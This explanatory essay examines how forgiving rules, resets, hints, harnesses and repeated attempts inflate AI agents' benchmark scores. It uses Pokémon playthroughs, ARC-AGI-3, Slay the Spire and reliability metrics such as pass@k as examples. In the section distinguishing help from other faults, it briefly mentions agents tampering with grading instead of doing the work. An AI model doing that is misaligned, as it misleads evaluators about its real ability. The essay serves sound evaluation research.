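# How environment design can inflate AI agents' benchmark results

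## What does an agent's score measure besides the agent?

An AI agent is an AI model, together with the software that runs it, that chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Agents repair programs, book flights and play video games. Developers compare them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring. The score depends partly on the tasks, though readers usually take it as a fact about the agent. The consequences of a mistake, the chance to start over, the number of ways to reach the goal and the amount of work the surrounding software does can all raise or lower the score, sometimes by a lot, without any change to the model.

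Two mazes each have twenty rooms in a row, with the exit beyond the last. Every room has a door forward and a door back, but the back door in the starting room never opens. A walker who knows nothing about the maze tries one of the two doors at random on each move. In the open maze, both doors work, so the walker keeps returning to rooms it has already visited. In the locking maze, every door locks behind the walker, so trying the back door wastes a move but doesn't send the walker back.

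The random walker leaves the locking maze after 40 moves on average, two for each room. In the open maze it needs an average of 2 moves to get past room 1, 4 more to get past room 2, 6 more to get past room 3 and so on, which adds up to 420. With a limit of 100 moves, it finishes the locking maze practically every time and the open maze in about 8 runs out of 100. Someone who saw only the results from the locking maze would report a success rate of 100% and might well conclude that the walker can find its way, even though it moves at random.

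The environment is everything the agent acts on and gets responses from. Here it includes the rooms and doors, the rules, the feedback and the limit of 100 moves. Agents built on language models also have a harness, which many developers call a scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the software between the model and the task. The harness assembles the text the model sees, passes on its tool calls, checks its outputs, and controls when to retry or stop. The model retains nothing from one step to the next except what the harness includes in its input, so a harness that stores good notes can make a model with a poor memory look like one with a good memory. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

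Environmental help is any feature of the environment or the harness that raises the score while the model stays the same. Inflation is the error a reader makes by crediting the agent with an ability that the help supplied. A related problem is the confound, a second difference between two test runs that could explain the difference in their scores. If an evaluator sends one walker through the maze with locking doors and a rival through the maze with open doors, the scores can't show which walker is better, because the doors could explain the difference.

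The underlying idea is older than language models. Its best-known statement is in Herbert Simon's *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), in the chapter *The Psychology of Thinking*. Simon describes an ant walking home across a beach. It climbs a small dune at an angle and goes round a pebble, leaving a track so irregular that someone shown a sketch of it might think it was made by a skier or a sailing boat. Simon argues that the ant is simple, and that the apparent complexity of its behaviour is "largely a reflection of the complexity of the environment in which it finds itself". Another small creature with the same home might leave a similar track.

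Simon called this an empirical hypothesis and described how to test it: attribute a few simple rules to the ant (climb steep slopes obliquely, detour around what it cannot cross) and see whether they account for its behavior on that beach and similar ones. He then made the same claim about human thinking. Weizenbaum (1975) criticized the ant passage as a prime example of scientists deliberately distorting reality and then taking the distortion for a complete account. Interpreting test scores doesn't require accepting Simon's view of people or even of ants. Evaluators can ask how much a score depends on the environment for one agent and one environment at a time, and they can often find out by replacing the agent with a simple substitute.

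Simon was explaining why behaviour looks complicated, whereas a benchmark mostly records whether it succeeded. The environment can be the source of either the complexity or the success. When he discussed humans, Simon counted a person's stored memories as part of the environment rather than the thinker, so he too had to decide where the agent ends and its environment begins. Evaluators face the same decision with a language model's notes file, and the answer depends on what they want to know.

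### Inflation is relative to a claim

Downing (2026), in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, reported that a decision model called Jev finished the 1990s role-playing game *Pokémon Red* in under a week in September 2026. Jev receives a list of options with some facts attached, picks the one it rates best, and returns a confidence value. It is not a language model and does not look at the screen.

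TecnoAndroid's *Pokémon Rosso completato da un’IA con l’aiuto di Claude Opus 5* describes the help Jev had with those picks. Whenever Jev got stuck, the developer, Andrew Boyd, had Claude Opus 5, a language model made by Anthropic, read the game log and rework Jev's options and facts. Useful suggestions from viewers also went into the options. The software's change log reached 474 entries, nearly all of which recorded an error and its fix. Jev tried to walk through one closed entrance 53 times and took the same stairs 124 times in ten minutes. In a separate project, Christian Mathiesen first had Jev choose the buttons directly, and it never left Pallet Town, where the game begins.

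The run shows that the system finished the game, if the system includes Opus 5, Boyd's repairs and the viewers. It also provides some support for the claim that Jev can choose sensibly from a well-prepared list. Claiming that Jev can plan over long periods would inflate the result, because the run doesn't show this and the 53 attempts at a closed entrance are evidence against it.

Psychologists who study mental tests have worked on this problem for decades under the name of validity. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, bring their approach to machine learning. On the account they adopt, validity is a feature of the way people interpret a score and not of the test that produced it. They write the step from score to conclusion as

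M ∧ A → I

where M is the measurement, I the inference someone wants to draw, and A the further assumptions that the inference needs. Their own cases are benchmarks for prediction, such as sorting images into classes, but the scheme fits agents without much strain. For Jev, M is the finished game and I is long-range planning. A must then contain at least two assumptions: that nobody can finish the game without planning far ahead, and that no other part of the system did the planning. With Opus 5 rewriting the options at every dead end, the assumption that Jev planned alone is in poor shape. The measurement still stands, and the honest response is to shrink the inference until the evidence covers it.

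*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) criticizes claims of general reasoning based on exam questions for the same reason. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide to that work for policymakers, reduces it to three questions: what is someone claiming, what did they test, and what evidence connects the two?

Zhang and colleagues observe that people read an agent's score as a property of the model when they compare models, as a sign of progress in the field, and as a property of the whole agent when they decide what to deploy. They argue that only the last reading is well defined. That seems right about the harness, since a customer who buys the model and harness together gets the harness's help as well. But the customer does not get the test's environment. If no mistake had consequences in the benchmark but every mistake does in the customer's accounting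 system, the score misleads the customer too.

### The two test beds

Much of the evidence on environmental help comes from two sets of games, the older of which is Pokémon. In *Pokémon Red* and *Pokémon Blue*, the player crosses towns, caves and mazes, trains a team of creatures, wins badges from gym leaders, and finally must beat a series of strong opponents. In February 2025, David Hershey of Anthropic began streaming Claude models playing the game. He explained in Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* that he wanted to see how Claude handles very long tasks. According to Mint, the independent developers Joel Zhang and Jonathan Verron built similar streams for Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT models, and AI laboratories came to use the games to track their models' progress. Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University saw merit in this because a game that long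 is closer to the jobs people now give agents than a list of separate questions is.

From the start, people read these Pokémon runs as evidence about long-range work, and help can inflate that kind of claim. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* reports that in April 2025 Gemini had got nearly twice as far as Claude with about a third of the actions. The comparison was confounded because the two models played through different harnesses. Gemini's included a text map of its surroundings, a large advantage for a model that reads the game's graphics badly. Zhang himself asked viewers not to treat his stream as a benchmark, and attributed Gemini's lead to a "better framework". Luck also affects the results. The essay estimates that a rigorous comparison would need at least ten full playthroughs, but each one takes weeks, and newer models would have replaced the ones under test by the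 time they were finished.

Language models have since finished the games repeatedly, with progressively less help. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed *Pokémon Blue* in May 2025 with an elaborate harness, and Claude Opus 4.7 completed *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 with a leaner one, as the essay *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* recounts. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 completed *Pokémon FireRed*, a later version of the game, from raw screenshots with no maps or navigation aids, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Language models can clearly finish the games, but it is harder to determine what the earlier finishes showed about the models themselves.

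The other test bed is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 small puzzle games described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most a handful of keys, an undo action and a click. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to discover both by acting, over a series of levels that build on one another. Human testers who had never seen the games could solve all of them. The foundation publishes 25 games as a demonstration. It keeps 55 semi-private, for testing models that it can reach only through their developers' servers, and another 55 fully private for its prize competition. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with a human.

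When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5% on the semi-private games. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The benchmark now has little room to separate the strongest models, but it remains useful here because the foundation has run one model on the same games through different harnesses.

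ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports headline scores of 62.7% with a minimal harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. The model's reasoning setting also differed between the two runs. With both at the maximum setting, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap.

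According to ARC Prize, the two harnesses measure different things. The minimal one compares models from different companies under identical conditions, while the richer one shows what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. The 98.6% score is fair evidence that Astra can work out unfamiliar games when run as OpenAI built it to run, but it would be inflated as evidence that the model can do so with only its own notes.

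### Six kinds of help

Environmental help comes in six main kinds.

| Kind of help | Example |
|---|---|
| Forgiving rule | Doors in the locking maze shut behind the walker, so it never loses ground. |
| Reset | An undo action in ARC-AGI-3 takes back the last move. |
| Hint | Zhang let Gemini know that it had to talk to one character twice to obtain a key. |
| Fixed route | The public ARC-AGI-3 games play out the same way each time, so a replay of human moves scores 100%. |
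| Harness support | A pathfinding tool walks Claude's character to any reachable square it names on the screen. |
| Human intervention during a run | Viewers' suggestions changed the options on Jev's list while it played. |

The kinds overlap. Zhang's hint about the key was also a human intervention, and a reset is often what makes a rule forgiving. Distinguishing them is still useful because an evaluator can usually remove one without removing the others.

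All six help an agent that is really attempting the task. They differ from leaked test answers, which the agent has already seen in training, and from tampering, where the agent interferes with the grading instead of doing the work. Several of these faults can affect the same score. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* says the models have clearly read Pokémon walkthroughs. The first Gemini run got well past an early Claude because Gemini had memorised that a tree it could cut down blocked the way out of one city. *ARC-AGI-3* reports similar evidence from an earlier puzzle series by the same designers. Gemini 3 used that series' private numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The new benchmark's private games are deliberately unlike its public ones, and its official leaderboard excludes scores on the public set.

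## How can an agent finish a game it plays badly?

The penalty for losing a battle in *Pokémon Red* is small. According to *Black out*, a page in the fan-written encyclopedia Bulbapedia, when every creature on the team has fainted, the player loses half their money and returns to the last Pokémon Center visited, where the whole team recovers. A player who hasn't used a Pokémon Center yet returns home instead, where the character's mother revives the team.

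The player keeps everything else after a defeat, including badges, items, and creatures at the levels they have reached. Someone who loses to a gym leader can return with a healthy team, often slightly stronger than before, and repeat the battle as many times as it takes to win. Like the locking doors in the maze, this rule preserves progress and makes failure a minor setback.

### Failing upwards

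After Anthropic published its first Pokémon results in February 2025, one online commenter objected that even a complete playthrough would reveal little about a model's ability to pursue a distant goal. The commenter argued that a player can't lose overall progress, because badges and victories over bosses are permanent. The stretch between badges is a series of fairly self-contained problems, such as beating a trainer or finding the way out of a cave. An agent with a reasonable chance of blundering through each problem will eventually "fail upwards", as the commenter put it, through all of them.

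The commenter also pointed out that the game's designers have already done the planning. Someone who starts a business has to work out what tasks are involved and what order to do them in. In *Pokémon Red* the designers have set the tasks, and blocked roads keep the player from getting too far ahead. A playthrough therefore tests whether an agent can solve a series of varied problems that someone else has laid out, but gives much less evidence about whether the agent could have worked out which problems to solve.

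In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) argue that long games like Pokémon Red demand sustained, coherent reasoning that simpler arcade games don't, because the player needs tens of thousands of steps, several different skills and a lot of exploration. They trained an agent by trial and error until it could play the first several hours, past the first gym leader and through a maze-like cave to Cerulean City.

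The two views can be reconciled. The game takes a great many steps, but the objection is that an agent rarely has to get many of them right in a row, because the game saves the result of each success. Pleines and colleagues also had to design rewards for intermediate progress to train their agent, so the agent didn't work out for itself how to divide up the task.

### The arithmetic of retrying

Suppose a game has 20 stages, and an agent passes each one with probability p on every attempt. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, each stage takes 1/p attempts on average, and the whole game takes 20/p. If a single failure ends the run, the agent must pass all 20 stages on the first attempt, which happens with probability p^20.

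| Chance of passing a stage (p) | Average attempts to finish if progress stays | Chance of finishing if one failure ends the run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | about 1 in a million |
| 0.7 | 29 | 0.08% |
| 0.9 | 22 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 20 | 82% |

If agents keep their progress after a failure, one that fails half the time needs less than twice as many attempts to finish as one that fails a tenth of the time. If a single failure ends the run, the weaker agent is more than 100,000 times less likely to finish.

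The forgiving rule hides this difference completely only if the time limit is generous. If both agents get 60 attempts, the weaker one finishes more than 99% of the time, so a benchmark that records only completion will rate them as equal. With 30 attempts, the weaker agent finishes about 5% of the time, while the stronger one almost always finishes.

*SpeedrunBench* (2026) measures how many frames of game time an agent takes to reach each milestone in *Pokémon Blue*, such as winning a badge. Claude Opus 5 won the first badge after 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol after 283,474 and Grok 4.6 after 477,140. The human record is about 40,435. All three models get full marks for winning the badge, although the slowest took about three times as long as the fastest. Frame counts show this difference, but they don't isolate reliability, because an agent can be slow either because it keeps failing or because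 it takes a longer route.

Small differences in reliability also matter more when one failure ends the run. *PokéAI* (2025) describes an agent that won 80.8% of its battles against wild creatures in Mt. Moon, an early cave, averaged over ten rounds of 50 battles. An experienced human player won 86%, which the paper calls comparable. If those were the chances of passing each stage in the 20-stage game, and players could retry failed stages, the agent would need about 25 attempts to finish and the human about 23. If one failure ended the run, the agent would finish 1.4% of the time and the human 4.9%.

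However, the real battles aren't independent trials, because damage carries over from one to the next. The human's total is the number of wins before both creatures on the team fainted.

The calculation also assumes that p stays the same from one attempt to the next, but in a real playthrough it rises and falls. Creatures gain levels, which makes the next attempt easier. An agent may also come back to a problem with a fresh idea. Claude Opus 4.5 spent about 8,000 steps (each a round of reasoning followed by some input to the game) walking around one gym without noticing that it could cut down a tree to get in. It gave up and explored a different area. When it returned more than 13,000 steps later, it found the tree almost immediately. But an agent that has written a false belief into its notes may repeat the same failed attempt for days, in which case the number of attempts is a poor guide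 to its chances.

### Stages that retrying can't pass

When the stages differ in difficulty, the average number of attempts is the sum of 1/p over all of them, where p is the chance of passing a stage on one attempt. The hardest stage can therefore take more attempts than all the others combined. Nineteen stages with p = 0.9 take about 21 attempts in total, and a twentieth with p = 0.001 adds another 1,000. If p is zero for any stage, the agent never finishes.

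Opus 4.5's run followed this pattern. It took about 29,000 steps to reach Silph Co., an office building with many floors, and then more than 50,000 steps to get through it. The agent needed a key card that lay on the floor in an out-of-the-way part of the building. It treated items on the ground as worthless and often mistook them for people, so it searched the same floors repeatedly for weeks. Then, on one trip, it picked up the card for no obvious reason.

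The next big obstacle, the Safari Zone, took only about 8,000 steps. The Cinnabar Mansion took 112,000. Switches there open some barriers and close others, and Opus 4.5 couldn't keep track of what each switch did. It kept writing incorrect information in its notes and then relying on it. Silph Co. and the mansion together took about four fifths of the steps in these four stretches of the game.

Opus 4.5 stalled in Victory Road, the last cave, where the player must push boulders onto floor switches. Opus 4.6 started a new run and reached the same cave in about 30,000 steps, a big improvement, but got stuck there for months. It solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach. The later puzzles had many more possibilities, and Opus 4.6 began to doubt that there was a switch at all.

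People who watched the runs disagree about what went wrong. Some say the models couldn't see the switches. Another viewer reports that Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed an odd-looking tile but usually dismissed it as an item or a decoration. At one point it wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped with the next puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its memory. If that account is right, the weakness had at least as much to do with judgement and memory as with vision. We can't tell which from the milestone where the run stopped, because either weakness would have stopped it in the same place.

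Opus 4.7 recognised the switches and finished the game in May 2026, with some changes to its harness, but it took nearly a day on one puzzle to realise it should keep pushing a boulder left. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how Google's Gemini got through the same cave a year earlier with a separate helper for boulder puzzles. That kind of help can get a model past a stage it couldn't pass alone.

The Claude runs count against a strong version of the "fail upwards" argument, that any agent with enough patience would finish. Opus 4.6 had months and wasn't making progress. In a game this forgiving, an agent's progress depends heavily on its weakest necessary skill, so a newer model that fixes a single weakness can go from stuck to finishing without being much better overall.

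### What the rules don't protect

*Pokémon Red* is less forgiving in some places than the rule on lost battles suggests. The final challenge is a series of five battles, and a player who loses any of them has to start again from the first. An agent that wins each battle half the time would need 62 battles on average to get five wins in a row, compared with about 7 for an agent that wins 90% of the time. If the game saved each win, the averages would be 10 and just under 6. Opus 4.7 needed a few tries. After a close defeat by the last opponent, it bought healing items and went on to win, so the defeat seems to have improved its next attempt.

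The move Dig can also undo progress. It takes the player straight out of a cave but resets the cave's puzzles. Earlier Claude models used it when they were confused and then had to redo long stretches. Opus 4.7 never had the move. When it found the item that teaches Dig, nobody on its team could learn it, and it later threw the item away to make room. Some viewers think this was an important piece of luck. Another thinks Dig would only have wasted time, because by then Opus 4.7's notes were good enough for it to solve the boulder puzzles again, which it did several times.

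The game even has a true dead end, though it is hard to reach. About halfway through, the player must pay 500 Poké Dollars to enter the Safari Zone and collect two things needed to go further. The Cutting Room Floor's *Bugs:Pokémon Red and Blue* explains that the game becomes unwinnable for a player who has no money, nothing left to sell, no trainers left to beat and no Meowth, a creature that can earn money in battle with the move Pay Day. Each defeat halves the player's money, so five in a row would reduce 10,000 to about 312. The designers removed this dead end in *Pokémon Yellow*, a later version.

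A more common problem is that the game protects its own record of progress but not the agent's. Engadget reported that during one early run, Claude deliberately let all its creatures faint so that it could escape from Mt. Moon. This was a clever use of the rule, which provided transport and healing. But when Claude woke up at a nearby Pokémon Center, it wrongly concluded that it had made it through the cave and deleted all its notes about Mt. Moon. It kept its badges, items and levels but lost what it knew about the cave.

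Viewers also saw Claude get stuck in a loop using the same trick. Route 4 runs on both sides of the Mt. Moon cave, and Claude had correctly noted that it leads to Cerulean City. But Claude wrongly concluded that it could get there without going through the cave. Whenever it wandered in and made progress, it lost on purpose to get back outside and look for a path that didn't exist. It reached Cerulean City only after 69 hours around the cave, when a second copy of Claude, which the harness used to review its play, pointed out that it was stuck. The forgiving rule may have made things worse, because each defeat set Claude back so little that nothing forced it to question its plan. Under a stricter rule, the first deliberate defeat would have ended the run and exposed the mistake.

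### A crowd plays the same game

One way to measure how much an environment helps agents succeed is to run a control agent, which is deliberately incapable, such as one that acts at random. A player pressing random buttons would take far too long to finish *Pokémon Red*, since many places require a long sequence of correct moves. It is also hard to beat a competent opponent by chance. In *PokéChamp* (2025), which tests agents in competitive Pokémon battles, a bot choosing random actions won 0% of its battles against Abyssal, an older program.

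Twitch Plays Pokémon is a rough substitute for a control agent. According to Engadget, 1.16 million people took part in a 2014 attempt to play *Pokémon Red* together by typing commands into a chat window. Thousands of players often competed to control the same character, so it rarely followed anyone's plan for long. The crowd still finished in about 392 hours, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's first completed run of *Pokémon Blue* took 813 hours.

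The comparison is weak evidence of whether the crowd or Gemini played better, because the crowd sent commands continuously while Gemini stopped to reason, and many people in the crowd could read the screen well and knew where to go next. The crowd's run is more useful as evidence about the game, because it shows that a player can finish without consistently following a single plan. The crowd still had to supply the knowledge that got it through the hard parts.

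### Games in which death ends the run

In the card game *Slay the Spire*, the player climbs a tower, fighting monsters and adding cards to a deck. A player who dies starts a new run from the bottom, and *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* describes the same rule in the sequel. *NetHack*, an older dungeon game, also ends the run when the character dies. In games like these, an agent can't keep retrying a fight until it happens to go well.

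Ou and Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, introduced SpireClimb, a benchmark that uses the original game. The agent has to choose cards and routes, click the right things on the screen and play for long stretches without help. Its score is the share of runs it wins. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of runs at the base difficulty. GPT-6 Astra won 98%.

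At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of runs and Astra won 17%, while the other models won almost none. Top human players win an estimated 85%. The rule on death is the same at both difficulties, so Astra's drop from 98% to 17% comes from the harder game, though the rule makes each additional mistake matter more.

If a run consisted of 20 equally hard and independent fights, as in the 20-stage calculation, a player with a 17% chance of winning the run would win about 91.5% of fights, and a player with an 85% chance would win about 99.2%. Under Pokémon's rule on lost battles, those two players would need about 22 and 20 attempts to finish, a difference hardly anyone would notice. In real runs, the fights aren't independent, because injuries and bad card choices carry over from one to the next.

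The models might have done well partly because their training data included so much about *Slay the Spire*, which is nearly ten years old. To check this, Ou and Chen also tested them on *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of its runs at the sequel's hardest difficulty, compared with about 95% for top humans. Mantell and Stewart caution that this setting is easier than the original's hardest, so Astra's higher win rate on the sequel doesn't mean that it plays the new game better. The result does suggest that the scores on the original came from more than memorised advice.

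The "fail upwards" argument may explain the early Pokémon runs, but the high scores at the base difficulty show that the best models of late 2026 can also finish a long game in which they can't retry a lost fight. A model that wins 98% of such runs is playing competently. The remaining gap between models and people appears at the hardest setting, where a small rate of serious mistakes is enough to ruin most runs.

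Strict rules can also mislead, because they make weak agents look equally bad. In the 20-stage game, agents with p = 0.5 and p = 0.7 would both almost certainly score zero in ten runs, though the second is clearly better. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* describes an assessment earlier in 2026 in which five model setups won no games. According to the developers, human players win only 16% of games at the lowest difficulty, so a score of zero could mean anything from barely understanding the rules to regularly dying near the end.

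The same article reports that researchers gave an agent a different kind of memory, and it won 3 out of 10 games without a library of stored tactics and 6 out of 10 with one. That is encouraging, but three more wins in so few games could easily be luck. Recording how far each losing run got would reveal more about weak agents than counting wins.

### Clocks that wait for the model

Forgiving rules can also allow slow play. In *Pokémon Red*, a battle waits for the player to choose a move, and a character who stands still on a road comes to no harm. According to Engadget, Claude wrote a paragraph of reasoning before each button press. In an action game that kept running during that time, the character would often die before Claude finished writing.

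The early Claude models took a lot of time to make progress. One run took roughly 35,000 actions, or perhaps 140 hours of play, to win three badges. People who record their times online take an average of 26 hours to finish the whole game, although they are probably keener players than most. A count of badges doesn't show this difference.

Designers of other tests have had to decide how much time to give agents to respond. VideoGameBench, a 2025 benchmark of 1990s games, had one version that kept running while the model generated a response and another that paused. The models of the time barely got past the beginning in either version, so slow responses were only part of the problem. The PokéAgent competition used an extended timer in its battles, which gave slower agents more time to choose each move.

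Extra time probably helps an agent that plans ahead. *PokéChamp* uses a language model to look several moves ahead, and according to the paper, it lost some games partly because time limits kept it from looking further.

Pausing the clock while an agent thinks doesn't weaken the evidence that it can do work overnight, such as repairing a program before morning. But the pause is a serious problem if the results are used to claim that the agent can handle a live phone call or drive a car, because responding too slowly is one of the main ways to fail at those tasks, and the test has removed it.

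## What do resets, save points and repeated attempts add?

*Slay the Spire* ends a run when the player dies, but an evaluator can start another run and publish the better result. The software that runs a test can also provide second chances that the game doesn't offer. People often call all these second chances retries, although they help in different ways.

| Second chance | What happens | What it spares the agent |
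|---|---|---|
| Restart | The task returns to its starting state and the agent begins again. | The consequences of the failed attempt, though it has to redo every step. |
| Restored save | The environment returns to a state partway through the task. | Repeating the steps it had already got right. |
| Undo | The environment takes back the last action. | Working out what an action will do before taking it. |
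| Best of several runs | The evaluator runs the task several times and counts it as solved if any run succeeds. | Succeeding reliably, and knowing which run was the good one. |

Restarting a task after each failure takes more attempts than reloading a save, and the gap grows quickly with the length of the task. In the imaginary 20-stage game, an agent that passes each stage half the time needs 40 stage attempts on average if it can save after each stage and reload when it fails. If each failure sends it back to the first stage, it needs 20 successes in a row, which takes (1/p^20 − 1)/(1 − p) stage attempts on average, where p is the chance of passing a stage. For this agent, that is about 2.1 million. An agent that passes each stage nine times out of ten needs an average of 22 attempts with save points and 72 without, so save points help the less reliable agent far more.

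### Once in eight tries, or eight times out of eight

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance of succeeding every time is p^k. With p = 0.3 and eight attempts, the agent has about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once and about a 0.007% chance of succeeding all eight times.

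Benchmarks report these two quantities as pass@k and pass^k. Pass@k comes from tests of code-writing models. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k as a measure of reliability. In its customer service simulations, a language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow the company's rules while using software tools to handle the request. The benchmark then compares the final state of the company's database with the correct one. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

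Evaluators don't know p, so they run each task n times and count the successes, c. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the standard estimate of pass@k for one task, and Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, give the matching one for pass^k:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

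C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. Pass@k is 1 minus the share of picks that contain only failures, and pass^k is the share that contain only successes. With 3 successes in 10 runs, pass@2 is 53% and pass^2 is about 7%. The benchmark's score is the average over all its tasks.

Pass@k is a sensible measure when something other than the benchmark's answer key can identify a good attempt. For example, a programmer can ask for eight versions of a function, run the tests and keep one that passes. A shop's agent gets only one attempt at each refund, so the extra attempts inflate the result if someone reads a pass@8 of 94% as the chance that the agent will handle the next customer properly.

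Pass@k is also useful in training. According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, a large gap between pass@1 and pass@k shows that a model can produce solutions it doesn't produce consistently, so further training may be worthwhile. But pass@k doesn't predict how well the model will perform after that training or set an upper limit on its performance.

### Extra runs help only on some tasks

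Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested an agent built on GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary jobs on a desktop computer. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% all ten times.

In a separate set of three runs, the same agent succeeded on 57.6% of attempts. If every task had a 57.6% chance of success, the agent would solve practically all of them at least once in ten runs and only 0.4% of them every time. The real figures are much less extreme because the tasks differ in difficulty. The agent always solved about 36% of them, never solved about 22%, and solved the other 42% some of the time. Extra runs can raise the score only on that last group, so using a benchmark's average success rate in the formula exaggerates the benefit of extra runs. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) also notes that repeated runs of one task are often not independent.

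The gap is still there in newer models. *E-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tasks that require exact changes to a product's data, with no partial credit. Kimi K3 solved 87.6% of the tasks at least once in three runs and 58.8% all three times. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 83.0% and 57.6%. Kimi K3 averaged 73.8% over single runs, so its score varies widely depending on which of the three measures is reported.

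In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage analytical work, GPT-6 Astra had the same pass@3 and pass^3 on one group of tasks, so it solved each task in the group either all three times or not at all. On a different group, 11 of 13 agents didn't solve any task all three times.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined whether reliability improves as models improve. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks. One was τ-bench, reduced to 26 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24. The other was GAIA, which tests general assistants on questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning.

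One study scores how consistent an agent's outcomes are on each task as (2p − 1)^2, where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails gets 1, one that succeeds half the time gets 0, and one with p = 0.3 gets 0.16. Consistency was low for all the models. A broader reliability score, which also covers how agents cope with faults and reworded instructions and how well they judge their own chances of success, rose only slightly over the two years studied, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA.

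Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, but this isn't necessarily a strength, because a model that fails a task every time gets a perfect consistency score. The study used only one harness per benchmark and doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026. It is good evidence that accuracy can rise a lot without much gain in consistency, but weaker evidence about whether that is still happening.

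Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed the randomness from three smaller models' choice of words, but the models' results still varied between runs. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. For each model, this share was still lower than the share of tasks solved in an average single run.

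### Go-Explore and the value of a save point

The best-known method built on saved states predates language-model agents. It was used on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player crosses rooms full of traps to collect keys and treasure. Rewards are rare and the traps kill quickly, so agents that learned by trial and error used to score very little.

*Go-Explore* (2019) introduced a method that stores the situations it has reached. It picks a promising one, returns there without trying anything new on the way, explores from that point, and stores whatever it finds. Because the game ran in a simulator, the method could return by loading a saved state. An ordinary agent would have to cross the same traps again each time, and one slip would keep it from exploring further on.

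Without any knowledge of the game, Go-Explore scored over 43,000 points, almost four times the previous best. When the researchers gave it some human knowledge about the game, its average rose above 650,000.

One objection to using save points is that most real tasks don't have them. A robot that drops a glass can't return to the moment before it fell. *Go-Explore* partly addresses this with a second stage that trains a player by imitation to carry out a solution reliably once the method has found it. That player doesn't need save points, and many robots train in simulators, where states can be saved. But the method still needed save points to discover the route, so its high scores are weak evidence that an agent could find such a route without them.

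*First return, then explore* (2020) includes a later version of Go-Explore that learns to play its way back to a promising place instead of loading a saved state, but the agent can still start a new game after a failure. The paper reports that Go-Explore can substantially beat the human record of 1.2 million points.

The agent that played its way back still had another kind of help, because losing a life carried no penalty. It learned to die on purpose, either to get past a hazard or to return to a room's entrance more quickly. It often reached the treasure room with no lives left, and a bug in the software stops a player on its last life from moving on to the next level. The researchers therefore ended the game at the first death for that version. Claude similarly took advantage of a rule that attached little penalty to failure when it lost on purpose in Mt. Moon.

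### Searching needs a way back

Some web and computer agents search by trying out actions, as a chess program tries out moves. The chess program does this in its own memory, but the agents do it on the actual website or desktop. They click a link, judge the page that appears, go back and click something else. To compare two actions properly, they have to start both from the same page in the same condition, so the search depends on being able to undo actions.

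*BEAP-Agent* (2026) describes computer use as a depth-first search. The agent follows one path until it has nothing left to try, then returns to the nearest earlier screen with an unexplored option. This works only if the earlier screen is still available, which is usually true of a settings menu but less often of a checkout page.

*WebOperator* (2025) distinguishes safe actions, which affect only temporary conditions and can usually be reversed, from destructive ones, which change stored data and may be irreversible. An earlier method by Koh and colleagues returned to a page by resetting the whole site and repeating every action that had led there. That works on a test copy of a website, but only the company that runs a real shop can reset its site. *WebOperator* instead tries the way back in a second browser tab, and switches to that tab only if each page matches the snapshot from the first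 visit. This protects the agent's main session from a failed attempt to go back, but it can't undo actions such as sending an email or placing an order that has already shipped.

A benchmark that restores its environment after each task removes most of the difference in scores between careful and careless agents. If one agent checks a file before deleting it, and another deletes the file, notices the mistake and reloads, both may get the same score. The careful agent may look worse if the benchmark counts steps.

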